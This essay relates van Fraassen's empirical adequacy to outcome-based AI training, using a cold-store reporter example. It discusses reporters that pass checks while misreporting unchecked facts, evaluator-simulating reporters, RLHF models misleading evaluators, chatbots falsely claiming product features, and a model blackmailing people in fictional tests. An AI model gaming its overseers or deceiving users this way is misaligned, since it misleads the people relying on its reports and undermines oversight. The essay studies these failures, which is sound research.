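# Observable facts and checked facts in outcome-based AI training

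## What is the difference between what is observable, what is observed and what is checked?

In outcome-based training, developers reward an artificial intelligence (AI) system for results that someone has measured or judged, not for how it reached them. Many such systems act as reporters: people ask them questions about the world and rely on the answers. The overseer is the person, team or program whose checks decide the reward. No overseer can check everything, so the reward depends on a limited set of facts, while the people who rely on the reports usually care about many more.

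In *The Scientific Image* (1980), the philosopher of science Bas van Fraassen argues that a good theory must be right about everything observable, including the observable things that nobody will ever observe. This standard is far more demanding than passing an overseer's checks, so an AI system can pass those checks and still fail to meet it.

### Van Fraassen's standard

Constructive empiricism is van Fraassen's account of the aim of science. Its rival, scientific realism, holds that science aims at a literally true account of the whole world, including electrons and fields. Van Fraassen holds that science aims only at empirically adequate theories, and that a scientist who accepts a theory need only believe that it is empirically adequate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructive Empiricism* explains that van Fraassen still reads theories literally, so a theory of electrons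 implies that electrons exist. A constructive empiricist can use the theory and explain things in its terms while withholding judgement on whether electrons exist.

In van Fraassen's first and simplest statement, a theory is empirically adequate exactly when its claims about observable things and events are true. Roughly, a thing is observable if there are circumstances in which we would observe it if it were present to us. Jupiter's moons are observable because a traveller who got close enough would see them, but electrons are not, because we would not see them however close we got. Detecting something with an instrument does not generally count as observing it, as van Fraassen (2001) wrote in *Constructive Empiricism Now*, and this makes some cases hard to classify.

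Later in the 1980 book, van Fraassen gives a stricter definition of empirical adequacy, which Hricko sets out in steps in *How to understand empirical adequacy as an aim of science*. Presenting a theory means specifying a family of models, each a way the world could be according to the theory. Certain parts of each model, the empirical substructures, represent only observable things. The "appearances" are the structures that measurement reports describe. A theory is empirically adequate if it has at least one model whose empirical substructures are isomorphic to all the appearances, meaning that they correspond one to one in a way that preserves structure. Van Fraassen illustrates this with Newtonian mechanics. We observe only a planet's apparent motion from a moving earth, not its true motion. Newton's models contain true motions, and the differences between them represent the apparent ones.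 If a single model gets every apparent motion right, the theory is empirically adequate, whatever the truth about absolute motion.

Van Fraassen uses "all the appearances" to mean all the phenomena there actually are, which "are not exhausted by those actually observed" (1980, p. 12), or even by those that anyone has observed or ever will observe. Some pages later he adds that "we won't measure everything that can be measured". The standard covers only what actually happens, not what would have happened had things gone differently. Philosophers who want to include those unrealised possibilities use a stronger standard, modal empirical adequacy.

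One might wonder what it could mean for a theory to fit something that nobody will ever encounter. Van Fraassen took up this worry in a later book, *Scientific Representation* (2008), with the example of a colony of bacteria in Antarctica during a certain 12 hours several million years before there were any humans. Nobody counted the bacteria and nobody ever will. All the same, there was some number of them when the 12 hours began and some number at each later moment, and those numbers together make up a function of time. Either that function is one of the empirical substructures of the theory's models or it is not. If it is, the phenomenon fits the theory, and no observer comes into the matter. (Single bacteria are too small for the naked eye, so the example sits a little awkwardly with van Fraassen's own view of instruments. The point about unmeasured quantities does not depend on it.)

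### Manifest adequacy

Under a weaker standard, a theory only has to be right about what people ever actually observe. Railton (1989) introduced this idea in *Explanation and Metaphysical Controversy* as a challenge to empiricists. Railton starts with the "observational theory", which contains everything a scientific theory implies about observable things, and removes every claim about things that nobody observes to get the "manifest theory". For example, the observational theory might contain both "All swans are white" and "All swan observations are white swan observations", while the manifest theory would contain only the second. A black swan on an island that nobody ever visits would make the first claim false but not the second.

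Railton's challenge is that an empiricist's reasons for believing only a theory's claims about what is observable also seem to be reasons for believing only its claims about what is actually observed. All the evidence anyone will ever have concerns things that someone observed. The manifest theory, which is limited to those things, claims less than the observational theory and fits the evidence equally well, so there will always be more reason to believe it. Railton's name for believing only the manifest theory is manifestationalism.

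Asay and Bordner, in *A Modest Defense of Manifestationalism*, later defined the standard in a way that can be compared with van Fraassen's definition. A theory is "comprehensively manifestly adequate" when it captures all truths about all observed phenomena, past, present and future. They included "comprehensively" because critics had tended to attack a weaker version that covered only the phenomena observed so far. They also count every observation, whether or not a scientist made it at work, so a customer who opens a crate of spoiled fish adds to the observed facts just as an inspector does. Hricko uses the shorter name "manifest adequacy" for this comprehensive version.

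Asay and Bordner acknowledge that even a comprehensive list of observed phenomena is tiny compared with a list of observable ones. They knew of nobody who had ever endorsed manifestationalism, though philosophers still dispute whether it is better to hold a theory to what has been observed or to what is observable.

### How outcome-based training works

Neither standard mentions rewards. In outcome-based training the reward is what shapes the system, and one round of it goes roughly like this:

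1. The system receives a question and gives an answer. Its parameters, the numbers inside it that training can change, determine how probable each possible answer is.
2. The overseer takes some of the answers and compares each with a reading. A reading is whatever an instrument, a log or an inspection shows about the matter in question.
3. The comparison yields a reward, which is simply a number: +1 if the answer agrees with the reading, say, and −1 if it does not.
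4. An algorithm adjusts the parameters so that answers with a high reward become more probable and answers with a low reward become less so.

Developers repeat the round many times. The overseer may be a person who grades answers or a program that runs tests on them.

In its simplest form the adjustment in the last step is

change in θ = η × r × ∇ log p(a | q, θ)

Here θ stands for the parameters, p(a | q, θ) for the probability that the system gives answer a to question q, r for the reward, and η for a small number that sets the size of the step. The symbol ∇ gives the direction in which to move the parameters to make the answer more probable. A positive r moves them in that direction, and a negative r moves them in the opposite direction. The formula has no term for whatever fact the answer is about. That fact can affect training only through r, and so only if somebody checks it. If nobody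 checks an answer, r is zero and the parameters do not change, whether the answer was true or false.

In practice, developers often train a second system, a reward model, to predict the overseer's verdict, and use it to score answers that no overseer has checked. These unchecked answers then receive a reward, but the facts behind them still have no influence on their scores, because the reward model learned from the overseer's verdicts on other answers. Training can still change the unchecked answers. The same parameters produce every answer, so an adjustment based on a checked answer will usually alter the unchecked ones too. Whether it makes them more accurate depends on what the system has learned to do.

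The second step involves a reading of the fact, which is distinct from the fact itself. Similarly, van Fraassen (2006) points out in *Representation* that scientists test whether a theory is adequate by comparing two representations: the theory's model and a "data model", a tidied summary of measurements. In the two-slit experiment with light, a physicist can divide the screen into small areas, record the proportion of hits in each, and then smooth those proportions into probability functions, which the theory has to match.

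Van Fraassen denies that a theory has to fit only the data model. He distinguishes being adequate to the phenomena from being adequate to the phenomena as somebody represents them. But he adds that someone who has adopted a graph of the deer population in Princeton as their own account of the deer cannot sensibly say that a theory fits the graph and then doubt whether it fits the deer. Similarly, an overseer who accepts a temperature log as the record of a cold store will treat agreement with the log as agreement with the temperature, even though the log may be wrong.

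### Four nested sets

The distinctions so far give four sets of facts, each of which lies inside the next:

checked ⊂ observed ⊂ observable ⊂ all facts

A checked fact is an observed fact that an overseer compares with a report in time to affect the reward. An observed fact is one that anyone observes at any time, even if that is too late to affect the reward. An observable fact is about something that people would observe if they were suitably placed, even if no one ever is. The set of all facts also includes facts about unobservable things, such as electrons.

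Realists and constructive empiricists argue mainly about the step from the third set to the fourth. Outcome-based training raises a more mundane problem about the gaps between the first three.

Suppose a company that stores chilled food uses an AI reporter to track it. Each month the reporter makes 1,000 claims, one per shipment, about whether the shipment stayed below 5°C. Anyone in the store with a thermometer could have read the temperatures, so all 1,000 facts are observable. Overseers check 120 of the claims and set the reward based on what they find. Customers learn the truth about another 180 after the reward is set, perhaps because the food spoils early or a shop keeps its own records. Nobody learns the truth about the other 700.

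| Facts behind the claims | Claims a month | Shipments that got too warm | Who finds out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checked | 120 | 12 | Overseers, in time to set the reward |
| Observed but not checked | 180 | 18 | Customers, after the reward |
| Observable but never observed | 700 | 70 | Nobody |
| Total | 1,000 | 100 | |

One shipment in ten got too warm in every group. Real cold stores would not be so even, but this assumption means the groups differ only in who finds out and when. If the reporter is more accurate about one group than another, the shipments themselves are therefore not the reason.

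To pass every check, the reporter has to be right about 120 shipments. Manifest adequacy requires it to be right about 300, since the customers' discoveries count as observations. Empirical adequacy requires it to be right about all 1,000. Like the Antarctic bacteria, the 700 shipments that nobody looks into are still observable, and each either stayed below 5°C or did not. The overseers do not check 88 of the 100 shipments that got too warm.

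### How easily the sets run together

Researchers who borrow van Fraassen's vocabulary for AI have swapped the words "observed" and "observable", which is easy to do. In *Constructive Empiricism for Explainable AI*, Müller, Toborek and colleagues set out to build a scientific "theory" of a black box, a classifier whose inner reasoning its users cannot inspect. In the abstract, they explain "empirically adequate" as "accurate with respect to observed data". In the body of the paper, they require a theory to be able to represent any possible observation but to agree only with observations already made, which they equate with perfect accuracy on the training data. Their algorithm sorts the inputs it has seen into boxes, each a set of value ranges with a label attached. When a new input lands in a box with the wrong label, the algorithm breaks up that box and rebuilds it.

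*Scientific Theory of a Black-Box*, a follow-up by the same group (Müller, Toborek and colleagues, 2026), describes empirical adequacy in its introduction as agreement with all observed phenomena, but a table of definitions a few pages later uses "observable". The paper then develops a requirement of agreement with all available observations, which guarantees nothing about behaviour that nobody has observed.

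The standard of Müller and colleagues is even weaker than manifest adequacy, because it leaves out future observations. Suppose a theory of the classifier fits every observation up to Monday, but an observation on Tuesday contradicts it. By their standard, the theory was adequate on Monday, stopped being adequate on Tuesday and can become adequate again if it is updated. The original theory was never adequate by van Fraassen's standard, and it was never manifestly adequate.

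The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts the philosopher Gideon Rosen's comparison between the hypothesis that a theory is adequate to all observable phenomena and the hypothesis that it is adequate to all phenomena observed so far. Current evidence does not favour either hypothesis, so someone who confuses the two cannot discover the mistake from that evidence.

The looser definition does little harm where Müller and colleagues use it. Their classifier does not change, its users can query it again whenever they like, and the first of the two papers separately requires a theory to predict unseen data well before anyone accepts it. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) avoids the slip by describing empirical adequacy in terms of "observable outcomes", as van Fraassen would. The looser definition would do more harm in the cold store, where a company could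 call its reporter empirically adequate based on 120 checks and say nothing about the other 880 shipments.

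## How can a reporter be right about every checked fact and wrong about observable ones?

Three hypothetical reporters say whether each of the cold store's 1,000 shipments stayed cold. Reporter A is right about every shipment. Reporter B is right about the 120 shipments that overseers check and answers "stayed cold" for the other 880. Reporter C is right about the 300 shipments that overseers or customers ever find out about and answers "stayed cold" for the other 700.

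| Reporter | Right on the 120 checked | Right on the 300 ever observed | Right on all 1,000 | Warm shipments missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 120 | 300 | 1,000 | 0 |
| B | 120 | 282 | 912 | 88 |
| C | 120 | 300 | 930 | 70 |

Only A is right about everything observable. B and C score well on the full thousand only because nine in ten shipments stayed cold. B is right 91.2% of the time but misses every warm shipment that the overseers do not check. C is manifestly adequate, since nobody will ever catch it in an error, but it misses 70 warm shipments that anyone with a thermometer could have found.

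All three receive the same rewards, +1 for each of the 120 checked claims and nothing for the rest, so no reward pushes B's parameters towards A's.

B and C need some cue to which claims will be checked or found out. A reporter that answered "stayed cold" every time would get 12 of the 120 checks wrong. To avoid those errors and still neglect the other shipments, B needs something in its input that distinguishes the two groups. For example, if the overseers only inspect shipments that leave through one loading dock, B could learn to use the temperature data for that dock and ignore it for the others, without representing the idea of a check. Random checks would remove this cue. C also needs a sign of which customers will discover a warm shipment, such as which shops keep their own records. The reward wouldn't lead a system to learn this, because the customers' discoveries come too late to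 affect it. Training is therefore less likely to produce C than B, and C is mainly useful for showing where the two philosophical standards differ.

### Why the score cannot settle the matter

Present evidence cannot distinguish between Rosen's two hypotheses, because a theory that fits everything observable also fits everything observed so far. Similarly, we would expect A, B and C all to score 120 out of 120. A later inspection could distinguish between them if it found a warm shipment that B had reported as cold.

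According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some opponents of scientific realism argue that we should not believe in electrons because rival theories fit the observable facts equally well. Rosen warned constructive empiricists against this argument. If we should not believe any claim that has a rival with equal evidence, then we also should not believe that a theory is empirically adequate, which is the belief constructive empiricists want to keep. An overseer who applied the same rule could never trust any reporter beyond the claims already checked. Trusting a reporter about the other 880 shipments requires a reason besides its score. One possible reason is that training tends to produce reporters like A.

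### The direct translator and the human simulator

B looks contrived, because its behaviour changes at a boundary unrelated to temperature. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a more natural way for a reporter to go wrong. In its example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the system, the predictor, forecasts what a camera will show after a given series of actions. Another part, the reporter, uses the predictor's internal computations to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. People train the reporter on scenes simple enough for them to be confident of the answers, hoping that it will also answer correctly about scenes they cannot follow, including ones in which someone has tampered with the camera.

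Christiano and colleagues make the problem precise by supposing that the predictor and the person each reason with a Bayes net, a network of variables in which arrows show which variables depend directly on which others. The two networks may describe the world with different variables. The predictor might have a variable for what is at each point in space, while the person has a single variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the vault" and "in a robber's pack".

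A reporter could learn to convert one network into the other. It would find the diamond's location in the predictor's variables and report the matching value in the person's terms. Christiano and colleagues call this reporter the direct translator. Another reporter, the human simulator, would use only the actions and the predicted video to work out what a person who saw them would conclude. The two reporters give the same answer wherever the person would be right. If the training data contain only such cases, both have the same loss, the measure of error that training reduces. If people mislabel some of the data in ways that a model of their reasoning can predict, the human simulator has the lower loss because it copies their mistakes.

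Unlike B, a human simulator doesn't need to tell which claims will be checked, because it follows one rule everywhere. Suppose the cold store's overseers would judge any shipment by the air temperature at the loading dock, and this gave the right verdict for all 120 shipments they checked. A human simulator would use the dock temperature for all 1,000, so it would pass every check but be wrong about any shipment that warmed up elsewhere in the building.

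### What the impossibility theorems prove

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) formulates this problem mathematically using causal influence diagrams. In these diagrams, circles stand for facts about the environment, squares for a system's decisions and diamonds for the reward. An arrow shows that one thing directly influences another, and an arrow into a decision shows what information the system has when it decides.

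Friedl and colleagues' main example is a weather reporter that receives a question and measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind speed, then gives an answer. Sunshine affects the measurements, but nobody records it. The diagram therefore has arrows from sunshine to the measurements and from the measurements to the answer, but none from sunshine to the reward. They make this a general rule: the reward can depend only on things the developers observe. If two days have identical measurements but the sun shone on only one of them, the answer "sunny" must earn the same reward on both days.

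Unlike van Fraassen, they call a variable "observable" if an agent has immediate access to it when making a particular decision, and "latent" otherwise. Their "observable" is closer to "observed" in the sense used for the cold store. Sunshine is latent in their diagram, although anyone who stepped outside would have seen it. They also say Neptune was latent for every astronomer until Johann Galle found it with a telescope in 1846. For van Fraassen it was observable all along, like Jupiter's moons. So an empirically adequate theory has to get many of their latent facts right.

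Friedl and colleagues distinguish a truthful answer, which is correct, from an honest one, which gives the value most probable according to the system's own model of the world. A football referee who trusts a linesman's mistaken report is honest but wrong. They prove that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable system with enough information to settle the question is honest exactly when it is truthful. Developers who therefore try to produce honesty by rewarding correct answers depend on an evaluator (the paper's term for the overseer) to assign the reward, and the evaluator can be wrong. Friedl and colleagues call a reporter that gives the evaluator's answer an evaluation simulator, which extends the idea of a human simulator to overseers of any kind.

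Theorem 5.1 covers evaluators that make learnable mistakes during training. A mistake is learnable if, given what the system observes, the evaluator's most likely verdict differs from the most likely truth. Suppose the cold store's overseers always pass shipments in insulated crates, and three of the 12 warm shipments they check arrived in such crates. Reporter A would now agree with the overseers only 117 times out of 120, while an evaluation simulator would still agree all 120 times. By the theorem, every "robustly capable" agent, meaning one whose answers earn the highest expected reward on all the training distributions, is an evaluation simulator. Random mistakes, such as an overseer occasionally misreading a thermometer, need not have this effect, because the truth is still the best guess at the verdict. The theorem also requires that the system's answers affect the reward only by being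 judged.

Theorem 5.2 deals with an evaluator that makes no mistakes in training but would make some in other circumstances. The proof compares two goals:

- give the answer that is most probably true
- give the answer that the evaluator will give

In training, exactly the same behaviour is best for both goals, so an agent pursuing either one earns the full reward. In at least one situation outside training, the evaluator is wrong and the goals require different answers. If the training strategy does not favour any robustly capable agent over another, it may therefore produce the evaluation simulator.

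Theorem 5.2 shows only that an indifferent training algorithm may produce an evaluation simulator, and it gives no probability. Friedl and colleagues define indifference to mean that, for all the developers know, the algorithm could output either agent, so the conclusion is already close to the assumption. The proof adds that both agents pass everything in training. The abstract describes the result more broadly, as showing that no feedback-based strategy that depends only on behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent. But an algorithm that depends only on behaviour need not be indifferent, because neural networks learn some rules more readily than others. If they learn to report the truth more readily than they learn to imitate an evaluator, the theorem does not apply.

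### Does simplicity favour the true answer?

There is a reasonable case that training might find the direct translator before the human simulator, if it favours simpler solutions. The predictor in the vault must already represent where the diamond is to forecast the video, so a direct translator only has to read this off. A human simulator has to model how people reason, including how all their concepts relate to one another. By the same argument, "report the temperature" is a simpler rule in the cold store than "report the temperature at one dock and say 'stayed cold' elsewhere".

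Christiano and colleagues consider penalizing complexity to strengthen this tendency, but they point out that for a large enough predictor, imitating a person could be simpler than translating. The human simulator's complexity depends on the human model, which stays the same size as AI systems grow, while the translator's complexity depends on how far the predictor's concepts are from ours. If a predictor represented a room as a collection of atoms, for example, a translator would need an elaborate rule to count the people in it.

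Christiano and colleagues are more hopeful about penalising computation time. A translator can reuse the predictor's work on what is happening, while a human simulator has to reason through the human model again. This advantage disappears if the training questions are easy for a person to reason about, since the simulator then needs little time. They leave open whether developers could choose questions hard enough to preserve it.

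In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center invited other proposals. Its *ELK prize results* reports that 197 arrived and 32 won prizes, and describes a counterexample to each main family of proposals. One idea was to reward reporters whose answers vary with the predictor's internal state even when the video stays the same, since a human simulator would give the same answer to identical videos. But a reporter could vary its answers without making them any truer, by using the internal state as a source of random numbers to pick among stories that fit the video.

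The Center rejects a proposal as soon as it can think of one situation, however unlikely, in which the proposal fails. This standard is sensible for a method that must never fail, but we need experiments to learn how often ordinary training produces a human simulator.

### What experiments have found

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran an early experiment on what happens when a system learns to satisfy hurried evaluators. They studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers train a system to score well on a stand-in for people's judgements. They used two language models that are small by today's standards, one to answer questions about long passages and one to write programs. They then gave 35 people up to three minutes per answer to judge the answers, and ten students up to ten minutes per program to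 judge the programs.

The programming half of the study is much like the cold store. Each problem came with 34 tests on average, and a program counted as correct only if it passed them all. But the training reward depended on just the two simplest tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had written only two or three simple tests of their own. After training, the share of programs that evaluators approved rose by 14.3 percentage points, but the share that were correct barely rose. On problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, evaluators accepted 29.6% of its programs before training and 47.9% afterwards. For one version of the question-answering task, the same acceptance rate rose from 41.0% to 65.1%.

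The question-answering results are much weaker evidence than they look. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the code had cut the passages so short that about 86–88% of the questions were unanswerable. The reward model never saw the passages, so it could reward correct answers only by accident. Chandna and colleagues restored the passages, switched to a newer language model and made some smaller changes. Accuracy then rose from 49% to 72% during training; it had not improved in the original set-up. They reran only one of the two question-answering versions and did not repeat the study with human evaluators. They also found that about a third of the programming prompts had been cut short, but did not rerun that experiment with full prompts.

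Together, the two studies suggest that a system can become more persuasive without becoming more accurate when its reward depends little or not at all on the truth, and that it can become more accurate when the reward depends on the truth again. That is encouraging for the 120 checked shipments. To learn about the other 880, we need experiments that train on one kind of case and test on another.

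Researchers have run many such experiments on "easy-to-hard generalisation", in which a model trains on easy questions and then answers harder ones. Hase and colleagues (2024) found that training on easy questions often worked almost as well on hard ones as training on hard questions did. In *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) ranked the questions in each of six sets by difficulty, using the results of thousands of language models. They split each ranking into ten equal groups, trained seven models on one group at a time and tested them on the others. Improvements were largest on groups of similar difficulty and shrank as the gap widened. Some models did worse on groups of very different difficulty than they had before training.

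The training method may explain part of the disagreement. Kordi and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to copy example answers. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) compares several training methods on planning problems, using only the simpler problems for training. Every method except plain supervised fine-tuning improved performance on the harder problems, and a form of reinforcement learning improved it most. Outcome-based training is a kind of reinforcement learning, so this is evidence for the hopeful side.

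Even so, these studies mostly measure whether a skill carries over. A model that fails a hard question may be unable to answer it, but the shipments nobody checks are no harder to report on than the others. A more relevant experiment would give a model a choice between the truth and something easily mistaken for it.

In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) did this with pairs of solutions to school mathematics problems, one right and one wrong. They picked one solution from each pair at random and added an irrelevant feature, such as a note that a character agreed with it or extra punctuation. They then tried several methods of getting a language model to identify the correct solution without telling it any correct answers to these problems. Some used no answers at all. Another trained a simple classifier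 on the model's internal activity, using easy statements about which of two numbers was larger, and applied it to the mathematics problems.

No method was reliable. Performance fell most when the irrelevant feature was the most prominent to the model. In a separate test on political statements, most methods picked out the speaker's political leaning even with a prompt about factual accuracy. These results count against the general claim that truth is the easiest thing to find inside a network. They are limited evidence about trained reporters, though, because Canavan and colleagues did not reward the model for its answers and ran most of these tests on a fairly small model.

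*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), a study by Anthropic of its own models, gives the clearest comparison between passing a test and behaving well elsewhere. It placed an older model, Claude Sonnet 4, in fictional situations where the model could achieve a goal by acting unethically, for example by blackmailing someone. The model did so 22% of the time. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an AI system behaving well in very similar situations reduced the rate only to 15%. When the examples also included the system's reasons for behaving well, the rate fell to about 3%, and with more examples of this kind to about 1%. But training on test-like situations did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits of the model's conduct in other situations.

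Kutasov and colleagues then tried examples less like the test, in which a user faced the ethical dilemma and the AI system gave thoughtful advice. Three million tokens (words or pieces of words) of this material lowered misbehaviour on the original test as much as 85 million tokens of test-like examples had. The model trained on advice also did better on an audit. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. When they left out a final step in which Claude rewrote each response to fit Anthropic's written principles, the misbehaviour rate was 19%.

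These experiments concern conduct, so they apply to factual reporting only by analogy. They still show that the problem of the three reporters can arise in practice. Two versions of the same model did equally well on the test, but one behaved better in situations the test did not cover. The difference came from what the developers had trained each version on.

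## What happens when the consequences arrive after the reward?

Both empirical adequacy and manifest adequacy cover future events. But developers have to set a reward on a particular date, and later events can't change it. If they want the reward to reflect a later consequence, they have to base it on a forecast. A system that can influence the forecast can raise its reward without improving the result.

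In the cold store, customers learn the truth about 180 shipments a month, 18 of which got too warm, but only weeks after the overseers have set the reward. Suppose the company wants the reporter's claims about these shipments to count towards the reward. At the end of the month, an overseer reads the claim and explanation for each shipment and predicts whether the customer will find the claim true. The reporter gets +1 if the overseer expects the claim to hold up and −1 if not. Suppose a truthful warning about a warm shipment convinces the overseer in only 12 of the 18 cases, because the paperwork often looks normal, while a fluent explanation of why the shipment must have stayed cold works in 17. Over the 18 warm shipments, the reporter would earn 12 − 6 = 6 by telling the truth and 17 − 1 = 16 by giving false reassurance. Training would therefore favour false reassurance, even though customers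 would still receive 18 warm shipments.

A human simulator only has to predict what the overseer will conclude. This reporter's answers also change what the overseer concludes.

### Foresight value and hindsight value

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, studied this problem with chatbots that advise customers. They distinguish two ways to estimate a person's utility, meaning how well things go for that person after the conversation ends:

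- The foresight value is the utility we would expect if the world were as the person believes it to be after the conversation.
- The hindsight value is the utility we would expect according to a separate "world model", which predicts what will follow from the person's decision.

Ordinary RLHF rewards something close to the foresight value, because people rate the chatbot before they know how their decision turned out. A chatbot can raise that value by telling a customer that a television has a feature it lacks. The conversation also affects the hindsight value, because it influences what the customer buys. But if the conversation is not an input to the world model, a false description of the television cannot improve the predicted outcome of buying it.

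Reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS) has four steps. The chatbot advises a user, the user decides whether to buy, a world model simulates the outcome, and an evaluator who has seen that outcome gives the feedback used for training.

In the main experiments, each shopping scenario offered three products, each with a price and eight features. The chatbot could see the full list but the user could not. A larger language model acted as both the simulated evaluator and the world model. For each task, Liang and colleagues collected 10,000 comparisons between conversations for training and kept 1,200 scenarios for testing. They scored true utility as −1 if the user bought a product without the required feature and 0 if the user bought nothing. A suitable purchase scored the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so a user who paid $1,500 when the cheapest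 suitable product was $1,000 scored 0.67.

These are the results for one small model, Llama-2-7B, with satisfaction rescaled to run from −1 to 1:

| Feedback used in training | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Simulated hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Simulated hindsight, with the small model as its own world model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

In one example, a customer needed a television with 8K resolution, and none of the three options had it. The chatbot trained on immediate feedback claimed that two of them did, while the one trained with hindsight said that none did. Training on immediate feedback also raised satisfaction and lowered utility when chatbots recommended restaurants and online courses.

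Liang and colleagues then tested two versions of another model on 200 people, using ten shopping scenarios. For each scenario, ten people used the version trained on immediate feedback and ten used the version trained with hindsight. Participants asked about products, decided whether to buy and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether their product met the requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product.

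| Training | First rating | Second rating | True utility | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate feedback | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Simulated hindsight | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

The first ratings are almost identical, so a developer who stopped there would have had no reason to prefer the better chatbot.

The study is good evidence that the timing of feedback matters, but it was an easy test of simulation. The products' features were fixed from the start, so the world model only had to reveal whether a product had the right feature. Predicting whether fish will spoil in a shop three weeks from now is much harder. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that longer chains of cause and effect will need more adaptive simulations. The training feedback also came from a language model, although real people tested the finished chatbots.

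A simulated future is still a model's prediction. Keeping the world model separate removes the incentive to persuade it, but does not make it accurate. If its mistakes were predictable, a reporter could get more reward by copying them, as in Friedl and colleagues' theorem about learnable errors. A simulated discovery also does not turn an unchecked fact into a checked one, because nobody has observed anything.

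Liang and colleagues also prove that, with enough steps of accurate hindsight, an evaluator's comparisons come arbitrarily close to those of someone who could see the whole future. After N steps, the error in comparing two outcomes is at most

γ^(N+1) × (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ)

Here r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest utility possible in one step, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes each step count for less than the one before. Suppose a step is a week and weekly utility runs from 0 to 1. If γ is 0.9, the largest possible total is 10, and the limit on the error falls from about 3.1 after ten weeks to 0.05 after fifty. If γ is 0.99, the largest total is 100 and the limit is still about 60 after fifty weeks. The guarantee is therefore reassuring only if late events count for little. Under van Fraassen's standard, which has no discount factor, a theory fails whether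 it is wrong about tomorrow or about the next century.

### Waiting for the real outcome

Developers can avoid the forecast by waiting to see what happens. Researchers have done this mostly with language models that forecast news events. The model gives a probability p that an event will occur, and its reward is usually based on the Brier score, (p − y)², where y is 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25. If the true probability is q, the expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which is lowest when p = q. The model therefore does best on average by reporting the true probability, and a persuasive explanation doesn't improve its score.

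Most of these researchers do not wait for the consequences. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, call waiting "too slow as a feedback loop for training". They point out that a language model's knowledge stops at some date, so later events are still in the future for the model. Developers can ask it to predict last spring's election, hide all news from the election onward and set the reward at once from the known result.

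*Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (Turtel, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) trained a model this way on questions from Polymarket, a betting site, and on automatically generated questions. *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) used questions generated from news articles and tested the model on questions written by people for the forecasting site Metaculus. In both studies, the model received news without having to search for it. *AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also trained the model to search for evidence, and had it forecast each event on several dates so that one outcome could be used to reward several forecasts.

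| Study | Training data | Time until the outcome | Brier score before and after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turtel and colleagues (2025) | 10,000 Polymarket questions and 100,000 generated ones | Varies; forecast on a random date before closing | 0.215 → 0.190 |
| Turtel and colleagues (2026) | 5,120 generated questions | Days to several weeks | 0.247 → 0.179 |
| Ye and colleagues | 1,028 Polymarket events, 3,965 dated forecasts | Varies; tests ran from under three days to over two weeks | 0.731 → 0.626 |

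The scores can't be compared between rows, because the questions differ and Ye and colleagues used a version of the Brier score for several options that runs from 0 to 2. The 0.190 also combines seven forecasts per question. Polymarket's prices scored 0.151 on the same questions, still well ahead of the trained model. *Do Your Own Research* (Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues, 2026) found a similar benefit with more than 2,100 Polymarket questions. Its model's stated probabilities became 30–40% better calibrated, meaning closer to how often events occurred.

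The cold store could do the same with last year's shipments. It would hide everything recorded after each month's end, ask a new reporter about the shipments and base its reward on what customers later found. Facts that came too late to train the old reporter would become checked facts for the new one.

This works only if the later information is really hidden. Chandak and colleagues found that more than 40% of the questions their system had selected contained the answer, even though they had told it to avoid this. When they trained the model on unfiltered questions, it got worse at forecasting.

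In *FutureWorld*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) waited for the outcomes. Each evening they had a model answer 500 questions about the next day, stored the answers, and looked up the results 24.5 hours later. The accuracy and Brier scores of the three small models they trained generally improved over eight days.

### Which outcomes ever earn a reward

Training on real outcomes removes the need for the overseer's forecast, but it can only use questions with a clear answer that becomes public soon enough to set the reward.

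Chandak and colleagues began with about 745,000 candidate questions drawn from 248,000 news articles. They kept only questions with one definite answer that the article settled by its publication date, and dropped those with numerical answers. After further filtering, 7% remained. Han and colleagues required outcomes that anyone could verify from public sources by the next evening. On average, 35.65% of the questions still had no answer available at the scheduled time, and the system discarded them. Han and colleagues acknowledge that some of those answers would have appeared a few days later.

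The closing date can also bias the answers. Suppose researchers collect settled questions in June, including one from April about whether a minister will resign by December. That question is settled by June only if the minister has already resigned, so every question of this kind in the collection has the answer "yes". Turtel and colleagues dealt with this in their 2025 test set by keeping only questions originally due to close before they built it.

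The cold store could introduce a similar bias by assuming that a shipment was cold if no customer has reported it warm. Suppose customers report 12 of the 18 warm shipments within four weeks and the other six later. If the company finalizes its records after four weeks, it will record those six as cold and reward the reporter for saying they were cold.

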